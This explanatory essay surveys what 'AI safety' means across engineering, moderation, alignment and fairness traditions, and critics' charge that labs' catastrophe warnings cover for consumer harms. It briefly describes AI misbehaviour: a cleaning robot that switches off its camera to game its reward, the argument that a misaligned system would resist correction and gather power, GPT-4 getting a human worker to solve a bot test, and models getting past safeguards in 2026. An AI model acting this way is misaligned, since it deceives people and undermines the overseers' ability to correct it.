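# The criticism that "AI safety" talk covers for harmful consumer products, and what labs and critics mean by safety

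## What "safety" meant before chatbots became consumer products

"AI safety" usually means efforts to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but people disagree about which harms it covers. The disagreement bears on what the leading AI companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. On 23 September 2026 their chief executives addressed the United Nations Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) invited software developers to launch their products directly to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". That is OpenAI's own count, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search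 Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* gives it as the weekly audience of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot.

Critics say the warnings cover for products that hurt people now. Amodei promised the Security Council, or came close to promising, that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary so that every technology it releases "is actually safe", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him. What he committed the company to depends on what "safe" means. A car engineer, a content moderator, a researcher who worries about superintelligence and a researcher who studies biased algorithms would probably each understand the promise differently, because their fields had their own ideas of harm and blame long before anyone sold a chatbot to the public.

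### Cars, toys and medicines

Engineers have used the word "safety" longest. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, summarise the engineering sense as protection from unintentional harm, meaning that designers keep accidental failures rare and ensure good outcomes under normal or foreseeable conditions.

Courts and legislatures turned this engineering aim into a duty. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable for injuries Donald MacPherson suffered when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. The court rejected Buick's defences that it had no contract with MacPherson, who had bought the car from a dealer, and that it had bought the wheel from another firm. It ruled that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people other than the immediate buyer if it knows they will use the product and that careless work will endanger them. That duty includes inspecting parts made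 by other firms.

American courts now generally recognise three kinds of product defect. A single item can be badly made, the design can make every item dangerous, or the seller can leave out a warning that users need. None of these requires intent. Courts consider foreseeable use as well as correct use, so a toymaker has to plan for a toddler who puts the toy in his mouth.

Who checks a product's safety, and when, depends on the product. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, without testing it for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety before selling a new drug. For cars, the US government sets standards, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and regulators can force a recall afterwards. Children's products fall in between,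 since an accredited outside laboratory has to test them. In all these cases, the company that sells the product has the main responsibility, and a buyer who uses it in an ordinary way does not have to be an expert.

### Moderators and marketplaces

Online companies developed their own use of "safety". By 1999 the auction site eBay, whose users sent money to strangers, was using the phrase "trust and safety" for its measures against fraud. Social networks later adopted the phrase for the staff and software that enforce their rules against abuses such as harassment, terrorist recruitment, child sexual abuse images and scams.

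In trust and safety work, the danger comes from other users. Moderators fail when they leave up something the platform's rules forbid and people see it, or when they remove something the rules allow. Since no large platform can examine every post before it appears, these teams tend to think in rates. Facebook, for instance, has published estimates of how many of every 10,000 content views are of material that breaks a given rule. A carmaker also accepts that some cars will be faulty, but it could not easily talk about brakes this way.

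Lin and colleagues use "safety" for harm that nobody intended and "security" for harm that an adversary causes on purpose. By that standard, a lot of trust and safety work is security work. But the platforms' usage stuck, which is one reason "safety" now covers deliberate misuse.

Platforms have less legal responsibility for their users' posts than manufacturers have for their products, at least in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it also protects good-faith decisions to take posts down. There are exceptions, such as the requirement to report child sexual abuse material that platforms find, but for the most part the company writes its own rules and decides how strictly to enforce them. A platform sued over a user's post can usually avoid liability because the user wrote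 it, whereas Buick could not avoid liability for a wheel because another firm had made it.

### Superintelligence, and a robot that cleans

The people who made "AI safety" the name of a field had almost none of this in mind. Lin and colleagues date the field's early concerns to the mid-2000s and to discussion of a hypothetical superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Two writers did much to shape it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring such a system about sooner, but came to believe it would probably be lethal unless its designers first solved some very hard problems. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience, including people who went on to found or fund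 AI companies.

The argument is roughly that a very capable system could have almost any goal, because skill at achieving goals doesn't make those goals good. Whatever its goal, the system will do better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off. So a system with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to gather power and resist correction, and if it can outthink the people who made it, they may not be able to stop it. In Bostrom's example, from a 2003 paper, a superintelligence whose goal is to manufacture paperclips converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into facilities for making them. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the task of giving AI systems the goals that people actually want them to have.

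Failure, on this view, means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Product law improves through lawsuits and recalls after accidents, which can't work for an accident that nobody survives. The people who might build the system therefore have to do the safety work before it exists. For years that work was done by a few dozen researchers, funded largely by donations, who had no customers or injured users to consider. Sceptics tend to attack the step from "could have any goal" to "will probably have a dangerous one", and there was little evidence either way while such systems did not yet exist.

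*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering. Amodei, then at Google, was the lead author, with co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper covered "accidents" in machine learning, meaning harm that follows from poor design, and used an office cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions reward speed and do not mention vases. It might switch off its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might be unable to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without asking its owner every time. It might push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying new ways to clean, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

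A product engineer would understand all of these failures, and the designer who specified the goal or the training badly is responsible for them. Amodei and his co-authors named privacy, fairness and security as neighbouring problems and left them to others. They were writing about learning algorithms in general, not about a product on sale.

By then some members of this community worked in industry. OpenAI began in December 2015 with the stated aim of benefiting humanity, and Amodei joined it in 2016. He and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, so people who had warned about powerful AI were now running some of the companies building it.

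### Bias and accountability

Another group of researchers started from systems that were already in use. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described software that systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people in favour of others. One example was airline reservation systems that listed flights in an order favouring certain carriers. The field grew quickly in the 2010s as courts, police forces, employers and banks began using machine learning. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, first held in 2014, led to a large annual conference.

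*Gender Shades* (2018) shows how this community works. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Overall accuracy looked respectable, at about 88 to 94 per cent, but splitting the results by skin tone and sex showed that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of them, compared with at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

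In this tradition, a system can work as its designers intended and still count as a failure, because of whom its mistakes harm or because the people it misjudges have no one to appeal to. Responsibility extends past the developer to the police force that buys a face recognition system and the legislature that allows the purchase. The remedies include outside audits, published documentation and, sometimes, not building the system. Many of these researchers called their subject fairness, accountability or justice rather than safety, and some came to distrust the word "safety" because they associated it with the other camp.

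A dispute at Google in December 2020 hardened the distrust. Gebru, who by then co-led Google's ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

By 2023 the two groups were quarrelling in public. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis in the history and philosophy of science, uses "AI ethics community" for those concerned mainly with immediate effects on people and "AI safety community" for those concerned with existential threats, though she warns that the borders are fluid and the labels contested. She attributes the quarrel partly to different ideas of what to study. Safety researchers tend to treat a model as something with inputs and outputs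 whose performance they can score. Ethics researchers tend to ask how institutions, markets and social norms shape a system and what it does to people once it is in use. Johnson, who took part in the arguments herself, offers this as one of several ways to understand the quarrel and grants that money and rivalry played some part. Still, her account fits the work fairly well. The failures of Amodei's robot don't depend on which office it is in, whereas the failures in *Gender Shades* only become visible when one asks who is in the photographs.

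### A model and a product

Both communities talk about "AI", which blurs the distinction between a model and a product. That distinction matters a great deal for consumer harm. A model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that is used to compute a likely continuation of a given text. A product is what a company builds around a model and offers to people. ChatGPT is a product that includes a model, standing instructions about tone and conduct, filters that block some requests and answers, a memory of earlier conversations, rules about age, a price and a marketing campaign.

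OpenAI reports on its consumer and business products separately. In one company update, it described ChatGPT as the leader in "consumer AI". In discussing its business with other companies, it said that GPT-5.4 was driving record engagement and that its API, which outside firms use to build their own products on its models, was processing more than 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. The same model can therefore be used in a hospital's records system, a homework helper and an app that sells simulated romance.

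An accurate explanation of how much of a common painkiller is dangerous is useful in software for nurses. The same answer from the same model may be disastrous if the person asking is a distressed fifteen-year-old who has been talking to the chatbot for four hours. Whether the company asks for the user's age, whether the software takes the previous four hours into account, and what it does next are decisions about the product. But the model can also cause problems in the product. If a model tends to invent facts, every product that uses it will have the same problem, and a filter will catch only some of the inventions. Testing the model alone therefore misses a good part of the risk, as does reviewing the app without testing the model.

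### November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as what it called a research preview, free to anyone with an account. The company had previously sold access to its language models, mostly to developers. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

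The launch brought all four kinds of safety into one company, and each is visible in the product. Alignment research supplied the training method. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Amodei among them, published a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of the system's attempts, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system is trained to score well with that second model. OpenAI used a version of this method to turn a program that merely continued text into one that answered questions politely and declined some requests. A technique from safety research therefore did much to make the product pleasant enough to sell, so it is hard to divide a lab's spending neatly into safety and commerce.

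OpenAI borrowed moderation from the platforms. An automatic filter warned about or blocked certain kinds of content, and the company said at the launch that it expected the filter to make mistakes. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT would sometimes show biased behaviour, which was a concern of AI ethics researchers. Ethical concerns arose again in January 2023, when the magazine *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a detector for such material. People in trust and safety would call that detector a safety measure, but an ethics researcher would count the way OpenAI obtained it among the harms.

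Product safety was the least prominent meaning of the term. A new drug needs approval and a new toy needs a laboratory test, but no American regulator had to examine ChatGPT before its public release. Users received a list of its limitations instead. Older liability rules did not fit very well either. A platform accused of hosting harmful words usually answers that another user wrote them, but a company cannot say this when its own software did. It was an open question whether courts should treat a conversation as a product, as they do a physical object such as a wheel.

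Google and Anthropic released chatbots within a few months of ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to IT之家. Free Press Journal reports that Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead, said early users mostly wanted help with writing and code, but over the past year had moved on to looking up people, products, money matters and their health. OpenAI said in December that more than 100 million individual and business users now pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

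Meanwhile, the phrase "AI safety" had come to cover more and more. Lin and colleagues point to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, where the term includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", a job that *Concrete Problems* had left mostly to security specialists. When a lab now announces that it has spent more on safety, the money may have gone to moderators, research on superintelligence, tests for bias or protections for teenagers who use its chatbot. The announcement can be true even if one of these gets very little.

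## The argument that safety talk hides harmful products

Critics think this vagueness suits the AI companies. In its strongest form, their argument is roughly that a firm selling a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can talk about two sorts of danger. Its product may hurt someone this week, perhaps by encouraging a disturbed user or producing a fake nude picture of a classmate, and fixing that costs money, slows releases and invites lawsuits. A far more powerful system may one day escape human control, and talking about that costs almost nothing now. So the firm talks about the future system, and as a result the public credits it with candour, legislators write rules for machines that don't exist yet, investors conclude that the technology must be extraordinary, and the chatbot on sale changes little.

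The argument does not depend on the catastrophe being a fantasy, though many of the critics believe it is. A car maker could be right about climate change and still use its climate speeches to put off questions about its brakes. This matters more than it did a few years ago because some early critics said flatly that there was no path from current systems to dangerous ones. That would be harder to say after the security breaches of 2026, in which AI models got past their developers' safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* (2026).

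### The summer of 2023

Two open letters set off the dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk signed it. In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that placed "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed, as did executives from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the warning came partly from people who sold AI systems.

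Meredith Whittaker, a former AI researcher at Google and now president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app, answered within days. She said "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was being used to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reports that she told a Berlin festival audience the real problems were bias, disinformation and the use of AI to scan phones and so get around encrypted messaging. She also mentioned the underpaid people who label training data. In an interview that Malay Mail (2023) carried the same day, she said meaningful regulation would have to come from "the people who are most at risk of harm", and that the industry already had too much influence over the rules. Doug Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* summarises her comments to *Slate*, in which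 she contrasted the harm that marginalised people suffer now with the harm that powerful people fear for themselves.

Others said similar things that June. Deborah Raji, who studies audits of algorithms, complained that the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, wrote in *New Scientist* that the claims were scary because they were "reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI. An editorial in *Nature* said talk of AI destroying humanity served the tech companies' agenda and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023) quote this line in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

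These were mostly short remarks, and none included figures showing that anyone had lost interest in present harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave fuller reasons that year in the magazine Undark. He thought the warnings helped the industry in two ways. First, responding to them would cost much less than fixing present harms. Action against extinction would probably consist of "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, whereas reducing bias or energy use takes staff and money that shareholders would rather keep. Second, the warnings made the technology sound enormously powerful, and he called such doomsaying "great marketing".

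Calo's two reasons are separate claims, one about cost and one about advertising, and other critics have added more. This literature mixes at least five claims, and someone could prove one without proving the others.

### Attention

The commonest claim is that catastrophe crowds out present harm. It needs three premises:

- The public's attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
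- What catastrophe gains, present AI harm loses. (Catastrophe could instead take time from climate change, or from football.)
- The companies' own warnings account for a good part of the shift, and not films, journalists or academics.

Calo defends the limits by pointing out that the signers of the May statement chose the word "priority". The second premise is harder to defend, because a person who starts worrying about superintelligence may well go on to read about deepfakes.

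AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decisions, has published the most developed version of this argument. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI industry's strategy with that of tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and this let them argue for decades that nobody knew enough to regulate. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril says Meta and YouTube did so in court in March 2026, when their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

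He argues that AI executives are using a new tactic. They talk up the danger of their product instead of playing it down, describing a future threat so large that discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes look small beside it, and then present themselves as the only people who can handle it. He says even the nuclear industry never tried this. He sees a precedent in Musk, who he says promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only on paper, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California.

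If the attention claim were true, press coverage, grants and bills about present harm should have fallen after the spring of 2023, or at least grown more slowly than interest in AI as a whole. People have since looked for such a fall in search data and grant records. For evidence, Kayser-Bril compares official documents. American papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 list the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society, but by September 2023 the Commission's president was talking about extinction. This comparison shows that officials began to discuss catastrophe, but not that they gave less attention to other risks.

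### Definition

Suppose a company checks whether its chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon and whether hackers can make it misbehave. The chatbot passes, and the company calls it safe. The company hasn't lied, but no one has checked how the chatbot affects a lonely fourteen-year-old.

In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024), a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, worked through this problem by asking what "safety" might mean. His first two senses, ordinary quality control and resistance to attack, roughly match the distinction that Lin and colleagues draw between safety and security. Companies check for resistance to attack by "red teaming", in which their own staff try to make the system misbehave. Deepak P. then imagines a program that turns down a job applicant for reasons that track her race or sex, even though it has no bug and no hacker has touched it. The applicant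 would have to complain, and she can't do that if the program gives no reasons.

He says exposing such harm could require openness about the code and training data, the goals that designers built in, and the grounds for each decision. He found that the government initiatives of late 2023 hardly addressed any of these. The United States did require developers to share safety results with the government, but that does not make the results public. A company can therefore pass off a system that does structural harm as "safe AI" as long as the harm stays hidden.

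His examples are predictive policing, insurance pricing and the pay that gig-work platforms set, so he is mostly concerned with institutions that use AI on people. His reasoning also applies to consumer products. A chatbot built for friendship or romance that keeps a user talking until three in the morning may also be working as its designers intended.

The argument holds only if a company tests just for the harms its definition of safety includes, no outsider tests for the rest, and the public assumes that "safe" describes the whole product. In that case, companies' safety documents should cover weapons and hacking at length and emotional dependence very briefly, and injuries should later appear in the categories nobody tested. The argument would be wrong about a company that tested for those injuries under another name, such as "wellbeing".

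A narrow definition can also limit the remedies people ask for. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence. On Murakawa's account, that made lawful violence seem acceptable, and reformers ended up modernising the police instead of challenging what they did. Chen, who directs policy at the research group Data & Society, fears that AI's critics will likewise win audits and risk reports while the collection of personal data and the weakening of workers continue. He supports making AI safer, but he thinks "safe" is too small a demand. He argues by analogy, and it would take years of AI regulation to test his claim.

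### Reputation

Deepak P. worried that the safety debate gives exploitative AI "a veneer of safety" that lets large technology companies go on making money as before. Others call this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

According to this argument, safety talk makes people trust a company more. Outsiders can't inspect a frontier lab's models or internal decisions, so they judge it by how it presents itself. A company that warns about its own technology seems unusually honest, so parents, schools, journalists and regulators ask it fewer questions, including about products unrelated to the warning.

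The technology writer Om Malik made a version of this complaint about Claude Mythos, the name Anthropic gave its most powerful model. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), he explains that a mythos is a story a community accepts without verifying it. He thinks a company that calls itself a safety company is asking for that kind of belief when it should be showing people its evaluations. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects to a related story, in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its builders can protect everyone from it.

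Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) looks at a more ordinary source of trust, the "system cards" that companies publish with new models. The cards describe how a company trained a model and where the model failed, much like the side effects listed in a drug advertisement. But drug companies must list side effects, while AI companies publish the cards voluntarily and choose what to include. GPT-4's card includes the now famous story of the model getting a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. According to *Quanta*, the card leaves out the prompts and human interventions that helped the model do this.

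Surveys and experiments could test the reputation claim fairly directly. If it is right, people who have just read a company's warnings about extinction should rate its current chatbot as safer than other people do, and regulators should be more willing to accept voluntary promises from companies known for caution. But the warnings could easily have the opposite effect. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, critics in Washington were not reassured, and one told CBS News that Amodei should explain how he would make AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it".

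### Regulation

Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre that criticises the industry's power. In the institute's *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI*, she tells an interviewer that OpenAI always qualifies its requests for regulation. She says the company asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". She thinks companies know regulation is coming and support the kind that would head off something bolder.

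Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, found the same pattern in a report that the US government commissioned. The report proposed that Congress ban training models above a certain amount of computing power, and suggested a limit just above what companies had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Bender (2024), *"AI safety" is AI hype*, observes that the bar always sits "conveniently just beyond what's already been built". The report also raised the possibility of prison for people who publish the inner workings of powerful models. Bender notes that it proposed no such penalty for taking artists' work or exploiting the workers who clean up a model's output, which would remain "business as usual". The report was less friendly to industry than this suggests, since companies would also have needed permission to train and release new models above a lower threshold. But both thresholds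 were based on computing power, and a small model can hurt a user as badly as a large one.

The other main example comes from Europe. Kayser-Bril recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules of American AI companies a few seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Deepak P. noticed that "safety" in the 2021 draft of the act mostly meant the safety of people, alongside their health and fundamental rights, but by December 2023 the European Parliament was announcing a deal to ensure that "AI in Europe is safe". His evidence for the later wording is a press release, though, which is weak support for a conclusion about a law. Von der Leyen may also have changed course for other reasons, such as France and Germany's wish to protect their own AI start-ups.

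The argument assumes that legislators get their idea of the danger from the companies, and that they are willing to pass only a limited number of AI laws, so that work on a law about future disasters displaces work on one about chatbots. The clearest sign of this would be a company that supports rules on hypothetical models while opposing rules on products it already sells. Calo thought Altman fit this pattern because he signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. The argument is hard to defend if legislatures pass both kinds of law and companies oppose both.

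### Hype

The "hype" in Bender's title refers to an exchange that began in March 2024, when the investment firm SV Angel published an open letter called "Build AI for a Better Future". OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were among its first signers. Bender wrote a parody and attributed the original to "the 'AI Safety' crowd". Safety researchers objected that they were nothing like the signers. She replied that "doomers", who fear the technology, and "boosters", who celebrate it, are having one conversation. Both, she argued, assume the technology is about to become immensely powerful, and both discuss it rather than the people who build and sell it or the people it harms.

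Warnings of danger can therefore serve as advertising, because a product that might end civilisation sounds capable of handling ordinary office work. *Quanta* calls the GPT-4 story "the best advertising money can't buy", because well-known writers repeat it for free. Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies* calls the habit "doom trolling" and asks the labs to "act like normal consumer product companies", which explain what their tools are for, justify the cost and promise not to do existential damage. Newport, a computer scientist, says it is possible to build useful products on generative AI without such fears.

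The claim holds only if customers and investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and the companies exaggerate. If an accurate warning attracts customers, the complaint is only that the company benefits from telling the truth. Evidence for the claim would include warnings that cluster around launches and fundraising, and independent tests that find less ability than the company described. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos was such a case. In April 2026 he said the fear around it was mostly marketing and that many smaller models were just as capable (Schneier on Security, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, 2026). Anthropic had then given access to only a small group of organisations, so most outsiders couldn't check either its claim or his.

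Critics say both that companies exaggerate what their products can do and that the products are powerful enough to ruin lives. These claims are in tension, but both can be true, because a chatbot can be poor at reasoning and still be very good at keeping a distressed person talking. Anyone who thinks the systems are weak needs an explanation like this for the injuries.

### Sincere people and the same result

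Critics often write as if executives did not believe their own warnings, but the strongest versions of the argument do not make that claim. Calo says he respects many of the people who signed the May statement, that some are mentors and friends, and that most of them are "genuinely concerned". Kayser-Bril recounts the history of the tobacco industry but doubts that the chiefs of AI companies held a secret meeting as tobacco executives did. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

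The other approach is to check whether people act as if they believe what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments, which none of them did. This is a weak test, since a person can fear a technology and also expect rivals to build it anyway. A reader commenting on Calo's essay suggested that perhaps the signers "want you to believe it because they believe it". *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* argues that records of what the founders said in private also point to sincerity, and adds that the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia mostly play down the danger.

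The consumer-harm argument depends very little on whether labs are sincere about safety. Even if everyone at a lab honestly feared superintelligence and most of its safety staff worked on it, a mother could read that the company puts safety first and let her son use a chatbot that nobody had tested on children. Her mistake would be natural, and no one at the company would have had to plan it. The arguments about attention, definition, reputation and regulation can all hold without bad faith. The argument about hype comes closest to requiring it, but an executive may exaggerate because he is excited.

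### Regulatory capture and "fear-based marketing"

Investors, rival companies and the American right also accuse the labs of using fear. Their charge resembles the critics' claims about regulation and hype, but they name different victims and propose a different remedy.

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules or officials meant to restrain them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative site, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in forty years never approved a new major airline to compete with the existing ones. In June 2023, Meyer reports, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" that regulation would protect from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen agreed with Whittaker that the fear of extinction was unscientific, but he wanted companies to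 build as fast as possible and dismissed much of the concern about bias and hate speech as "niche morality".

David Sacks, also a venture capitalist, brought the accusation into government as President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that takes his side. In May of that year he had granted that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that Anthropic took these concerns further than the evidence supported. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for government testing of models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and said the delays would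 let China win.

Altman made a version of this argument against a rival, Anthropic, in April 2026. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for a public release, and had offered it to eleven organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. On a podcast, Altman compared this to telling people that you have built a bomb, that you are about to drop it on them, and that you will sell them a shelter for 100 million dollars if you accept them as customers. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* (2026) reports that he called this fear-based marketing and thought it a convenient way to justify keeping AI in a few trusted hands. He also conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release some very dangerous models differently.

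Altman was describing a competitor, and he had signed the extinction statement himself. In August 2026 he faulted the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). A month later he gave the Security Council his own warning.

Andreessen and Sacks say the harm falls on start-ups, open-source developers and a country in a race with China. Whittaker, Bender and Calo say it falls on users, workers and people whom software misjudges. Sacks wants the government to stay out of approving models, while Whittaker, Bender and Calo mostly want more rules for products already on the market. The two groups also disagree about intent, because "strategy" implies a plan and most of the consumer-harm argument doesn't depend on one. The same law could therefore support one complaint and not the other.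 For example, licensing that only large labs could afford would support Sacks's complaint, even if it protected chatbot users very well.

The two camps come closest to agreeing on product liability, which a court imposed on Buick in 1916. On 13 September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling on the labs to slow down together, Sacks told him and Altman to go ahead, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he adds: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Five days later, the column on regulatory capture noted that Amodei's essay does not mention liability. It argued that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does to people.

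A lawyer for an injured chatbot user could use that sentence unchanged, but Sacks's example of a liable product was a model that enables "a truly damaging cyberattack".

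## Competing definitions of AI safety

A product engineer would call both the cyberattack Sacks had in mind and the injury to a user whom a lawyer might represent failures of safety. Few people who write about AI safety use the phrase so simply, and the differences are easiest to see in a case where nothing dramatic happens.

Suppose a widower of sixty starts talking to a general-purpose chatbot in the evenings. Its designers gave it a warm manner, a memory for personal details and a habit of ending replies with a question, because people enjoyed that version more and came back to it more often. The chatbot works as designed, and nobody hacks it. It tells him nothing false or rude, and he never asks for anything dangerous, so it never has to refuse him. Eight months later he talks to it for four hours a night, has left his choir, rarely rings his brother, and can't settle when the service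 is down.

### What the companies say

OpenAI's definition of safety is broad enough to include him. *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones" and sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and disruption of society. One of its examples of misalignment, an AI that might "influence humans to take actions they would otherwise not", is close to his case. OpenAI adds that the harm from each kind of failure can range from hurting one person to permanently damaging humanity.

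OpenAI's definition of safety starts with the benefits of AI. A widower who depends on a chatbot enjoys the conversations, as perhaps many other lonely people do. Someone at OpenAI could worry about his dependence and still conclude, without misusing the word, that the safest course is to leave the chatbot unchanged. The company says it deals with each risk according to its impact and how much it can do about it today. It also says that society should set broad bounds on how AI behaves, though for now the company mostly weighs the benefits against the risks itself.

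OpenAI came to this view by changing its mind about how AI would develop. It once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, so it made sense to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution as practice, and OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with the company learning from each how to make the next one safe, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In an older post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had already called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately.

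This is an odd way to protect the widower, because the company learns about dependence from people who have already become dependent. Researchers in a drug trial also learn from people they harm, but unlike the company's users, those people volunteered to be studied.

A more recent statement by OpenAI's chief executive directly mentions harms on the widower's scale. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that the company's duty to minimise harm includes "preventing catastrophic harm, but also minimizing local harms". He promises to err on the side of caution while the evidence is uncertain and to relax the constraints as more evidence comes in. But the same passage commits OpenAI to giving users very broad latitude, and the widower is an adult who wants to keep talking. Altman doesn't say which principle takes priority in a case like this. *Hello World*, a post on a blog that OpenAI's researchers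 write for other researchers, has a different emphasis. It repeats OpenAI's definition and adds that the company treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic".

In the texts relevant to the widower's case, Anthropic lists harms instead of giving a one-line definition of safety. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a "Unified Harm Framework" that Anthropic's staff use to think about harm from its chatbot in five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. The framework goes back to Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025). The widower's injury fits under both "psychological" and "individual autonomy", so Anthropic names it more plainly than OpenAI does. But Anthropic calls the framework a lens rather than a formal grading system. In an archive of its voluntary commitments, the company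 says it has adopted capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it would need stronger safeguards, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. It says it also studies and assesses risks in other areas, such as child safety and discrimination, but it has not tied a threshold to injuries like the widower's.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, is Google DeepMind's main statement on AI safety. It covers harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, which it sorts into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and it concentrates on the first two. Harm to a single user is too small to fall within its scope. That limit is reasonable for a paper about artificial general intelligence, but it means others at Google need to address harm to individual users.

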